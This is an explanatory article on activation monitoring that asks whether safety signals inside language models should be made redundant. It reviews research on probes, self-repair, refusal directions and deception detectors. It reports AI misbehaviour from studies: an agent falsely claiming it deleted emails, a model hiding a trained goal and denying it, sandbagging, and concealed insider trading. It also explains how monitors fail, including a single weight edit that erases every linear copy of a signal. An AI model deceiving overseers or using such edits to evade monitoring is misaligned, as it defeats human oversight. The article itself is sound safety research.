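# Should safety-relevant signals inside AI models be made redundant for monitoring?

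## What is an internal safety signal, and what would make it redundant?

Activation monitoring means supervising a language model by reading the numbers it computes internally, instead of relying only on the text it produces. An internal safety signal is a pattern in those numbers that reliably accompanies something an overseer wants to know about, such as that a request is dangerous or that the model's report contradicts what it has just observed. A monitor is any system that raises an alarm about a model's behaviour, and it often depends on one such pattern in one place. If further training moves the pattern, or an attacker suppresses it, the monitor can stop detecting the problem while the model otherwise works normally. One possible remedy, borrowed from engineering, is to train the model to carry several copies of the signal, so that the monitor can lose one and still raise the alarm.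 Few experiments have tested this remedy directly.

Interest in internal signals has grown because text is becoming a poorer guide to what models do. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a statement of plans from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through written reasoning than its predecessor. Text can also omit what an overseer is looking for. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Deception Team at FAR.AI, 2026) describes a model the team trained to slip the word "incidentally" into answers about physics and to deny having any such goal. Another model questioned it and got only convincing denials. The team argues that strategic deception,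 which has to stay consistent across many situations, probably requires an internal representation of the truth the model is concealing, and that a monitor could find this representation.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. The vector at one layer for one token is called an activation. It typically has thousands of entries, and a single entry usually means little by itself.

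Concepts often correspond to directions instead. A direction is a line in activation space along which a concept such as harmfulness varies. If the activations for many harmful requests form one cluster and those for harmless requests form another, an arrow from the center of the harmless cluster to the center of the harmful one gives a rough harmfulness direction. A new request's position along that arrow is some evidence of which cluster it belongs to.

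A probe is a small classifier that automates this judgement. To fit one, a developer collects texts with known labels, runs them through the model, and saves the activations from one layer. A linear probe then takes a weighted sum of each activation's entries. In the notation of Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, with a small rearrangement, a text of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ gets the score

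$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b$$

where the fitting procedure picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that the scores predict the labels as well as possible. The weights themselves define a direction, and the probe measures how far the average activation lies along it. A fixed function $\sigma$ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when $\sigma(s)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

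Averaging over all tokens can miss a few dangerous sentences in a long document, because they barely change the mean. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Anthropic, 2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead scored each token separately, kept a running average in which each new token counted for half, and used the highest value it reached. Their probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, and added almost no computation because the model produces its activations anyway.

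### From a score to an alarm

The probe's usefulness depends on its threshold, which sets both its recall (the share of bad cases it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags). Lowering the threshold raises both. Since nearly all traffic to a popular model is harmless, the false-positive rate has to be very low. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would produce ten thousand false alarms a day.

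Researchers often summarise a probe with a different number, the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a monitor operates at only one. Suppose 98 of every 100 harmless cases score below every bad case, and the other two score above every bad case. The AUROC is 0.98. But a developer who can tolerate only one false alarm per hundred harmless cases has to set the threshold above all the bad cases, so the recall is zero.

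Something close to this happens in practice. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday chores in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, under pressures such as a conflicting instruction from an authority or a limit on searches. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota while clearing out a mailbox, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A language-model judge compared the agents' reports with the record of their actions. The researchers then replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and fitted probes to its activations. On real Gemini runs, the probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. A combined detector, which raised an alarm if any of three probes (for false claims, concealment and evasive wording) crossed its threshold, reached 0.943.

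| False-positive rate, per neutral turn | Recall, false-claims probe (37 bad runs) | Recall, combined detector (39 bad runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

At the strictest setting, a probe with a nearly perfect AUROC caught 7 of 37 bad runs. The false-positive rates in the table may also understate the chance of a false alarm during a run, because they are per turn and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns. The probe read the activations of a separate model replaying the transcript, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe on the acting model's own activations would do better or worse. The combined detector did worse, but that isn't evidence against redundancy, because its three probes were looking for different things.

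Other results look much better. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in settings that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety tests. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. But the threshold for that rate was set on ordinary chats unrelated to deception, which are probably easier to distinguish from lies than honest reports on the same task would be. The probe also sometimes fired on text about deception that had no deceptive intent, and the paper concludes that it is insufficient as a robust defence. Cunningham and colleagues score their classifiers only on false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, giving more weight to the low end, to avoid being misled by the headline number. An extra copy of a signal should likewise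 be judged by whether it improves recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate.

### Where activation monitors run now

Google uses probes in the public versions of Gemini. Experiments by Kramár and colleagues on spotting requests for help with cyberattacks informed that deployment. The researchers report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attackers, who design inputs with knowledge of the monitor. They recommend passing the cases on which a probe is unsure to a language model that reads the text.

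Anthropic has developed a similar production-grade system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), in which a linear probe screens the traffic and a second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. Anthropic also monitors with tools that translate activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, in which one copy of a model learns to describe an activation in text and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. According to Lindsey, such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough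 to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly calls the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques "poorly understood".

### Four things that people could mean by redundancy

A copy is one encoding of a concept that is enough to detect the concept, or to trigger a behaviour, when the other encodings are removed. Researchers check this by ablation, which means removing a component or a direction from the model's computation and seeing what changes. A system is functionally redundant if it has several copies and still works after losing any one of them. For a monitor, "still works" would mean acceptable recall at the same false-positive rate. The proposal is to train models until they pass that test. Several different arrangements look redundant from outside but offer different protection.

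- Several probes reading one signal. A developer fits five classifiers to the same layer, and all five end up measuring position along much the same direction. This guards against one badly fitted probe. If the signal itself fades, all five scores fall.
- Several copies in one layer. The layer encodes the concept along more than one direction, and a probe can still detect it after the removal of any one of them. A disturbance to the whole layer threatens them all.
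- Copies in different layers. Here the residual stream can mislead. A probe at layer 30 may succeed only because layer 10 wrote the signal and nothing has erased it since, in which case removing it at layer 10 blinds probes at both. The later signal is a separate copy only if later layers can compute it afresh. They do sometimes make up for part of an ablated component's effect, which researchers call self-repair, so only an experiment can settle the matter.
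- Signals computed in different ways. One might depend on the subject of a request, and another on a mismatch between a tool's output and the model's report of it. An input that hides the subject could leave the mismatch visible.

Evidence that differently computed signals are useful comes mainly from pairing a probe with a classifier outside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the two appear to pick up complementary information and can be more robust together than either alone. Cunningham and colleagues sometimes found that a low-compute first stage followed by a strong classifier slightly outperformed the strong classifier alone, and they suspect the two made uncorrelated errors. These results concern detection on fixed test sets, and neither study trained extra copies of a signal into a model.

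Copies of a signal also differ in whether they affect the model's behaviour. Some would only inform a monitor, so deleting one would not change what the model does. Others also cause behaviour, and the best-known example is the refusal direction, whose removal stops a model from refusing harmful requests. Extra copies of that kind could keep the model refusing after an attack on one of them, which is the aim of a training method called fail-closed alignment, but they would not necessarily improve a monitor's recall. A monitor-only copy could improve recall but would not keep the model refusing, and it may be more fragile. The FAR.AI team argues that internal representations tend to be "load-bearing", meaning that suppressing them damages the model's abilities. If that is right, training would tend to preserve a signal that the model uses, but would not similarly protect one that only the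 monitor uses.

### What the copies would have to survive

A signal can fail under several kinds of pressure, and a copy that withstands one may be useless against another. Unusual inputs are the mildest kind, since they can occur without anyone intending harm. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. An adaptive attacker is worse because they search for inputs the monitor misses. Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can edit them to remove a direction entirely, without needing a clever prompt.

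Further training is the last pressure and the hardest to measure. Teaching a model new skills changes its activations, and training that rewards the model for avoiding alarms can directly weaken the signal. To help determine what has happened, a developer can compare the original probe, fitted before the further training and applied unchanged, with a refitted probe, trained on the changed model's activations. If only the refitted probe works, the information has moved and the developer can still track it. If both fail, the information may be gone, or it may have taken a form that this type of probe cannot read.

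Probes take so little compute that a developer could run dozens, which makes redundancy practical. If two copies each missed 10% of bad cases independently, only 1% would get past both. Anyone trying to disable the monitor would have to find and suppress every copy, and if the model relied on those copies for its tasks, suppressing each one would make it less useful. Disagreement would also be informative, because when one copy fires and another that normally agrees with it doesn't, something has probably changed in the model or the input. A human could then investigate before both copies fail.

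The case against redundancy begins with the independence assumed in that sum, which is hard to achieve. Copies inside one model share training data and much of their computation, so a single event can disable several at once, which is called common-cause failure. If the model does not recognise a harmful request because its form is unfamiliar, there is no signal to copy and no probe fires. Training that penalises alarms affects every copy the monitor reads, and could teach the model to produce the same behaviour without activating them. Each additional probe that can raise the alarm by itself also adds false positives, which forces the thresholds up and loses some of the recall gained. Building the copies also means altering the main model. Cunningham and colleagues chose not to train safety classification into the model they were guarding, because doing so risked side effects on its performance,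 made the safeguard harder to patch, and complicated an already complex training process.

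## How much redundancy do language models already have?

Ordinary training leaves language models with some redundancy, although developers don't aim for it. Researchers discovered this when they removed parts that looked essential and the models often still gave the right answer. Those experiments measured next-word predictions, so they are only an analogy for monitors and refusals. They do show how a network behaves when it loses a part, and the explanation of that behavior has changed a good deal since 2022.

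### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tried to explain one narrow skill of GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two names' logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities) was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

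The researchers traced most of this skill to 26 heads. Some detect that one name appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from the repeated name, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. To check that they had found all the name movers, the researchers ablated the three together, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. The logit gap shrank by only 5% instead of collapsing, because other heads had begun to write the right name into the output.

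Wang and colleagues identified the eight heads with the most influence after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Only four of these behaved much like the original name movers before the ablation, so not all eight were good copies. Of the other four, two gave both names equal attention, one favoured the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

They guessed that dropout had caused the effect. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. If they were right, redundancy would be easy to produce and explain. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

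"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, to measure each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated and all later layers respond. Ablation can also disrupt whatever depends on the layer, so the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but for most layers it was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. The paper names this compensation after the Hydra, which regrew its severed heads. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

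Much of that 70% did not come from a backup component. Late MLP layers normally reduce the leading answer's logit, and they reduce it less when it is lower. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This counts as repairing 70% of the damage, even though no other component holds a second copy of the answer. By layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation was of this kind.

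### Partial and noisy self-repair

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the study of self-repair from narrow tasks to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. It defined self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that the model makes up for when the head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The paper found self-repair in several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied enormously from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

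Part of the effect came from arithmetic. Before a transformer computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains is scaled up. If nothing else responds, the change in the right token's logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

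where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 10, a head contributing 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit drops by 0.31 instead of 0.5. More than a third of the loss has vanished without any component doing anything new. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and warn that the figure is rough.

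Small sets of neurons supplied much of the rest of the repair by suppressing less, but the neurons differed between prompts. In one small model, no single neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. A designer who wanted to rely on this kind of repair therefore couldn't identify a specific part of the model that would provide it.

The backup name movers also move names in ordinary text, so they are not only backups. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many layers gradually refine the model's prediction, and that a later head does a job whenever an earlier one hasn't already done it. That would make backups a by-product of how transformers work. But they report that the model does not seem to compensate for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token.

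### Was the repair there all along?

A normal ablation compares a model with and without a component, so it can't distinguish a part that switches on after the loss from one that was counteracting the component all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually varied the strength of a signal to tell the two apart. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they argue that much apparent self-repair is the second kind.

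Their task was to judge statements true or false, using pairs that differed in a single fact. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set the signal in these core neurons to a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and at −1 it is reversed. They then measured how much each later direction $r$ contributed to the right verdict. A spare that switches on after a loss should stay flat for a while and then rise. Most directions instead followed a straight line:

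$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, which the paper calls counterweights, and positive for the other 16, which pass the core's signal along. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well, with an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

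This is a good argument against the idea that a model detects damage and activates a replacement, but it is weaker as a general theory of self-repair. Nearly all the evidence comes from one task, measured at one token. The researchers chose directions whose output vocabulary related to truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about models in general. Three of the ten reachable heads in GPT-2 small remain unexplained. GPT-2 small also kept choosing the right name after losing its three main name movers, so the information must have reached the output by some other path, whether or not we call that self-repair.

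The intercept, $\text{own}_r$, is the useful quantity in the equation for designing redundancy. It is what the direction contributes from other sources when the dose is zero and the core carries no relevant information. A true spare would need a large positive intercept, whereas a counterweight can produce a lot of apparent repair with an intercept near zero, because its whole response depends on the signal it seems to replace.

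### How redundancy hides from ablation tests

Suppose a model refuses a request if either of two circuits detects that it is harmful. If a researcher ablates either circuit alone, the model still refuses, so neither circuit seems to matter. But ablating both would make the model comply. Wang and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to explain why a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour and still be an incomplete account of it.

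Testing combinations of heads is the obvious fix, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Their circuit and the full model behaved alike when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that made the logit gaps of the circuit and the full model differ by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original gap. Their account was therefore still missing something important, even for a very simple skill in a very small model.

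Rushing and Nanda are less worried about this because finding a circuit only requires deciding which components matter, and a few matter so much more than the others that partial repair rarely hides them. That seems right for finding the main components, but it helps less with counting copies, because a spare may contribute almost nothing until the main component fails. An auditor who ablates a deception signal and sees no change can't tell whether the model never used that signal or has another copy of it. LayerNorm and counterweights can also reduce the effect of an ablation, so a small effect doesn't prove that a second copy exists.

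### One refusal direction, or several?

An early finding in safety research suggested very little redundancy. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the difference between its average activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. They did this at many layers and token positions to get a list of candidate directions, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on a validation set. Removing this direction sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful test instructions, while adding it made models refuse harmless requests, including one model that refused to list three health benefits of yoga.

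The experiment shows that one direction can control refusal. It doesn't show that there is only one, because the procedure was designed to pick a single winner. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched with an optimisation method instead of averages and found whole cones of refusal directions. A cone consists of every mixture

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

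of a few perpendicular basis directions $b_i$, leaving out the zero vector. To belong, a direction had to increase refusals when added and stop them when removed, without disturbing answers to harmless requests. So a bigger cone is a larger set of directions whose removal disables refusal, which is nearly the opposite of a set of spares.

The same paper points out that two directions at right angles may not count as separate copies, because they can still depend on each other. Later layers are nonlinear, so removing one direction can change how strongly the model represents the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that stayed unaffected when they ablated the others. They found several, though the effect on refusal weakened as they looked for more.

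Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether models use different directions when they refuse for different reasons. They collected 11 kinds of prompt that models decline, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too vague to answer, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, each kind had its own direction. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular, was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though some pairs were almost perpendicular.

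The interventions suggested that refusal is less widely spread than it looks by that measure. Pushing Gemma 2 9B along any of the 11 directions made it refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. One direction produced moral disapproval, for example, and another produced a complaint about missing information. The team then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into a small number of active features, and found that the 11 directions relied heavily on a shared core of features.

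The results of removing directions were harder to interpret. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all the categories turned 81.1% of refusals into compliance in Gemma, and 69.5% and 87.1% in the other two models. Removing the direction for a single category did so for at most 14.1% of refusals in Gemma, probably because the single-category directions were poor estimates of what the categories had in common, not because of strong redundancy. The "hydra" refusal features described by Prakash and colleagues, whom Joad and colleagues cite, are a better candidate for redundancy, because they stay dormant until earlier features are suppressed. Given the 2026 critique of self-repair, it would be worth suppressing those earlier features gradually to see whether the dormant ones really switch on.

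A monitor may be able to use signals other than refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, at different token positions. A model could still represent a request as harmful after an attack had suppressed its refusal, which is encouraging for a probe that reads harmfulness. However, harmfulness and refusal are two related signals, not two copies of the same signal.

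### Fifty-five kinds of harm

Harmfulness covers many things, and a model might represent each of them separately. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each for one subconcept such as employment scams, racial hate or weapons. They then asked how many independent directions the 55 weight vectors contained. Their measure, the effective rank, is the smallest number of directions, $K$, that accounts for a chosen share $\tau$ of the vectors' total squared length:

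$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2 \;\ge\; \tau\left(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2\right)$$

Each $\sigma_k$ is a singular value, which measures how much of the set lies along its $k$-th most important direction. Fifty-five perpendicular vectors of equal length would have an effective rank of 53 at $\tau = 0.95$. The 55 probes had an effective rank of 1 at every layer except the second-to-last, so they were mostly measuring the same thing.

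It is less certain what the probes were all detecting. Each probe used only ten harmful prompts, and the safe examples came from ten prompts in a general instruction dataset. A direction common to all 55 could partly reflect how that dataset's prompts differ from other prompts. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data of the same kind but only 65% on other datasets.

The paper's most relevant experiment for monitoring came next. The researchers removed each probe's own direction from the activations and trained a refitted probe on what remained. The refitted probes were still highly accurate, so the layer must have carried the distinction along more than one direction. It is tempting to call the second one a copy. But suppose the average harmful and harmless activations differ by a vector $\delta$. Removing a probe's weight vector $w$ leaves a difference of

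$$\delta' = \delta - \frac{w^\top \delta}{w^\top w}\,w$$

which is zero only if $w$ and $\delta$ point along the same line. Probes trained on few examples rarely line up that well. The refitted probe may have been reading the rest of the same signal, and whatever wipes out that signal earlier in the network would defeat both probes.

Shah and colleagues also removed all 55 directions from five layers while the model responded to 100 harmful prompts. The share of safe responses barely changed, going from 89% to 91%. Other directions may have made up for the loss, or the model may never have used these 55 to produce its responses, and the ablation alone doesn't show which.

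Maruyama and Pace, in a technical report from the MARS 4.0 research programme, had far more data per category and found more structure. They followed seven categories of harm through 39 checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 7B, from its random starting point to the finished chat model, with 1,000 training prompts per category. The directions for these categories shared a component but never merged. Violence and non-violent crime stayed close to a general harm direction, while privacy violations stayed well apart. The two teams used different models and different ways of finding directions, so this result doesn't flatly contradict the rank of 1. But it suggests that 55 probes with ten harmful prompts each could miss differences that a larger sample would reveal.

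They also found a serious problem with measuring spread by probe performance. Their directions separated harmful from harmless prompts very well at the first checkpoint, before the model had learned anything, so the directions must have been picking up particular words. When the researchers had the test prompts rewritten in different vocabulary, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell from around 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories. Two probes that both depend on particular words would look like backups for each other on an ordinary test set, but a change of wording would make both fail.

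### Probes for different kinds of deception

Differences between signals clearly affect how well probes detect deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) started from the deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. That probe was trained on factual statements that the model processes twice, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to be deceptive. The team kept the statements and wrote new pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment, forgery and lying under pressure. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets, using Gemma 2 9B.

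| Dataset | Standard probe, AUROC | Best type-specific probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Model explicitly told to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sticking to an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Contradicting known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe averaged only 0.721 across all ten datasets. In the worst case, the standard probe scored below 0.5, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example from the paper, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, but it answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer, while a probe trained on overt lies did not.

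The right-hand column is optimistic, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. In one check, they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, where it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. In another, they generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types. The probe intended for a type beat the standard probe in 12 cases, but ranked among the top three in only 8. Matching the probe to the type helps, but the labels are an imperfect guide to which probe will work.

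The scores from the 16 probes fell into four clusters, so the probes did not provide 16 separate signals. Six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, had an average correlation of 0.85. Six others, including those for bluffing and concealment, had a lower average correlation of 0.53. The probes for backstabbing, hoaxes and pretence formed a third cluster, and the counterfeiting probe was alone in the fourth.

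Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied what lets a probe work on a kind of deception it wasn't trained on. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using only role-played deception, then tested them on concealed insider trading and on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. A probe using the full activations reached an AUROC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They also split the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training data vary along them. A probe trained on the same role-play data, but using only a well-chosen set of 13 to 15 components, reached 0.929 and 0.832.

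The useful signal was therefore already present, but the ordinary probe had put its weight on other components. Finding the right components required labelled examples of the new deception, which a developer often won't have. Without them, using a language model to judge written descriptions of the components recovered 78% of the improvement on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. The best components also differed between tasks, with only five appearing in the best sets for more than one of the three test datasets. These results are suggestive at most, because they come from one model and one training set.

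The probe adds those 13 to 15 components together, and each may carry only part of the evidence, so they can't be assumed to be copies of one another. Nobody removed one and checked whether the probe still worked with the rest.

### Specialists and spares

Researchers can find more than one direction related to each of these concepts. Functional redundancy is a stronger property, and it depends on which cases each direction can detect. Suppose a monitor has two probes, both set to the same low false-positive rate. One catches 90% of concealment and 10% of fabrication, and the other does the reverse. Together they cover both kinds of deception well, but if training erases the signal behind the concealment probe, recall on concealment drops to 10%. To be functionally redundant, each probe would have to catch most cases of both kinds and keep working after the other's signal was erased.

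The deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues mostly fail one half of that test or the other. Probes whose scores differ are good at detecting different types of deception, so the others can't fully replace one that is lost. Where several do well on the same type, as happened with evasion, hoaxes and forgery, the researchers suspect that the probes share a general signal of deceptive intent. If so, they agree because they all read the same copy of that signal. The refitted harmfulness probes of Shah and colleagues come closest to showing a spare that a monitor could use, since they worked after the original direction was removed. But that experiment measured accuracy on prompts much like the training data. It did not measure recall at a low false-positive rate, or test whether one disturbance earlier in the network would make the original and refitted probes fail together.

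## When does a second copy inside the network add protection?

A toy model with invented numbers shows precisely how a spare signal differs from the rest of the original signal, and which losses a second copy would survive.

### Four copies in a toy model

Suppose a language model marks requests as harmful or harmless along $k$ perpendicular directions at one layer. In each direction, a harmful request shifts the activation by $+a$ and a harmless one by $-a$. Everything else the model represents adds independent noise with standard deviation $s$ in each direction.

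A probe that reads one direction gets two bell curves of scores, with centers $2a$ apart and a spread of $s$. A probe that adds up all $k$ readings gets centers $2ak$ apart. The noise grows more slowly because independent errors partly cancel, and its standard deviation is only $s\sqrt{k}$. Dividing the gap by the noise gives the separation

$$d = \frac{2ak}{s\sqrt{k}} = \frac{2a\sqrt{k}}{s}$$

No other linear probe does better, because when every direction is equally informative, unequal weights reduce the signal more than the noise. A 1% false-positive rate requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless center. Recall is then $\Phi(d - 2.33)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. Setting $s = 1$ gives the following results.

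| Arrangement | Separation | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, $a = 1$ | 2 | 37% |
| Four copies, $a = 1$ | 4 | 95% |
| Four copies, one removed | 3.46 | 87% |
| Four copies, combined direction removed | 0 | 1% |
| Four weaker copies, $a = 0.5$ | 2 | 37% |
| Four weaker copies, one removed | 1.73 | 28% |

Copies that always move together act as one stronger signal. A single direction with $a = 2$ would also have a separation of 4 and a recall of 95%. The two arrangements differ only in how they respond to damage. If the model lost the single direction, recall would fall to 1%, whereas four copies can lose one and still catch 87% of harmful requests. But someone can disable either arrangement with one edit by removing the combined direction. They can find that direction without knowing how many copies there are by subtracting the average harmless activation from the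 average harmful one, which is how Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction.

The last two rows keep the total signal strength, $ka^2$, equal to that of the single copy. Recall returns to 37%, so the earlier gain came from adding signal, not from splitting it. Some limit like this is realistic because LayerNorm rescales the whole residual stream, so a model can't make everything in it stronger at once. Splitting the signal still gives some protection, since recall after losing one part is 28% instead of 1%.

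Recall is 87% only if the probe stops reading the lost direction. If further training erased the signal there but left the noise, the original probe would keep adding that noise to its score. Its recall would be 75% after the developer reset the threshold, and refitting the probe would restore it to 87%. The four signals are also copies in a loose sense, since each one alone catches only 37% of harmful requests. For any one of them to catch 95% alone, $a$ would have to be 2 in every direction, which takes four times the total signal strength.

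Independent noise is a generous assumption too. An unfamiliar style of writing might push all four readings the same way, and averaging can't remove an error they share. If the shared noise has standard deviation $c$, the separation becomes

$$d = \frac{2a\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{s^2 + kc^2}}$$

which never exceeds $2a/c$. With $a = s = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, recall is 30% with one copy and 69% with four. It approaches 95% only as the number of copies goes to infinity, and four copies reached that figure without shared noise. Neuroscientists have studied the same limit in populations of neurons. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* describes a result by Moreno-Bote and colleagues in which shared noise along the signal's own direction caps the available information, however many neurons one adds.

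### One edit can remove every linear copy

The weakness to a single edit does not depend on the toy model's simple noise. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear probes cannot beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. A constant guess gives every text the same score. "Beat" means achieving a lower average penalty under a convex loss, the kind of penalty developers normally use to fit linear probes.

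A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score on the class's average activation. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at that average score. So the probe can do no better than if it had received only the class averages, and when these are equal, it can't beat a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, starting from the best constant guess and giving the probe a small weight along the difference reduces the standard logistic loss.

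For a concept with two values, the difference between the averages is a single vector $\delta$, whether the layer holds one copy or four hundred. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes this difference while changing the activations as little as possible on average. If the activations have mean $\mu$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how their entries vary together, the edit for a two-valued concept is

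$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

The fraction is itself a probe reading that estimates how much of $\delta$ the activation contains, allowing for correlated noise. The formula then subtracts that amount of $\delta$.

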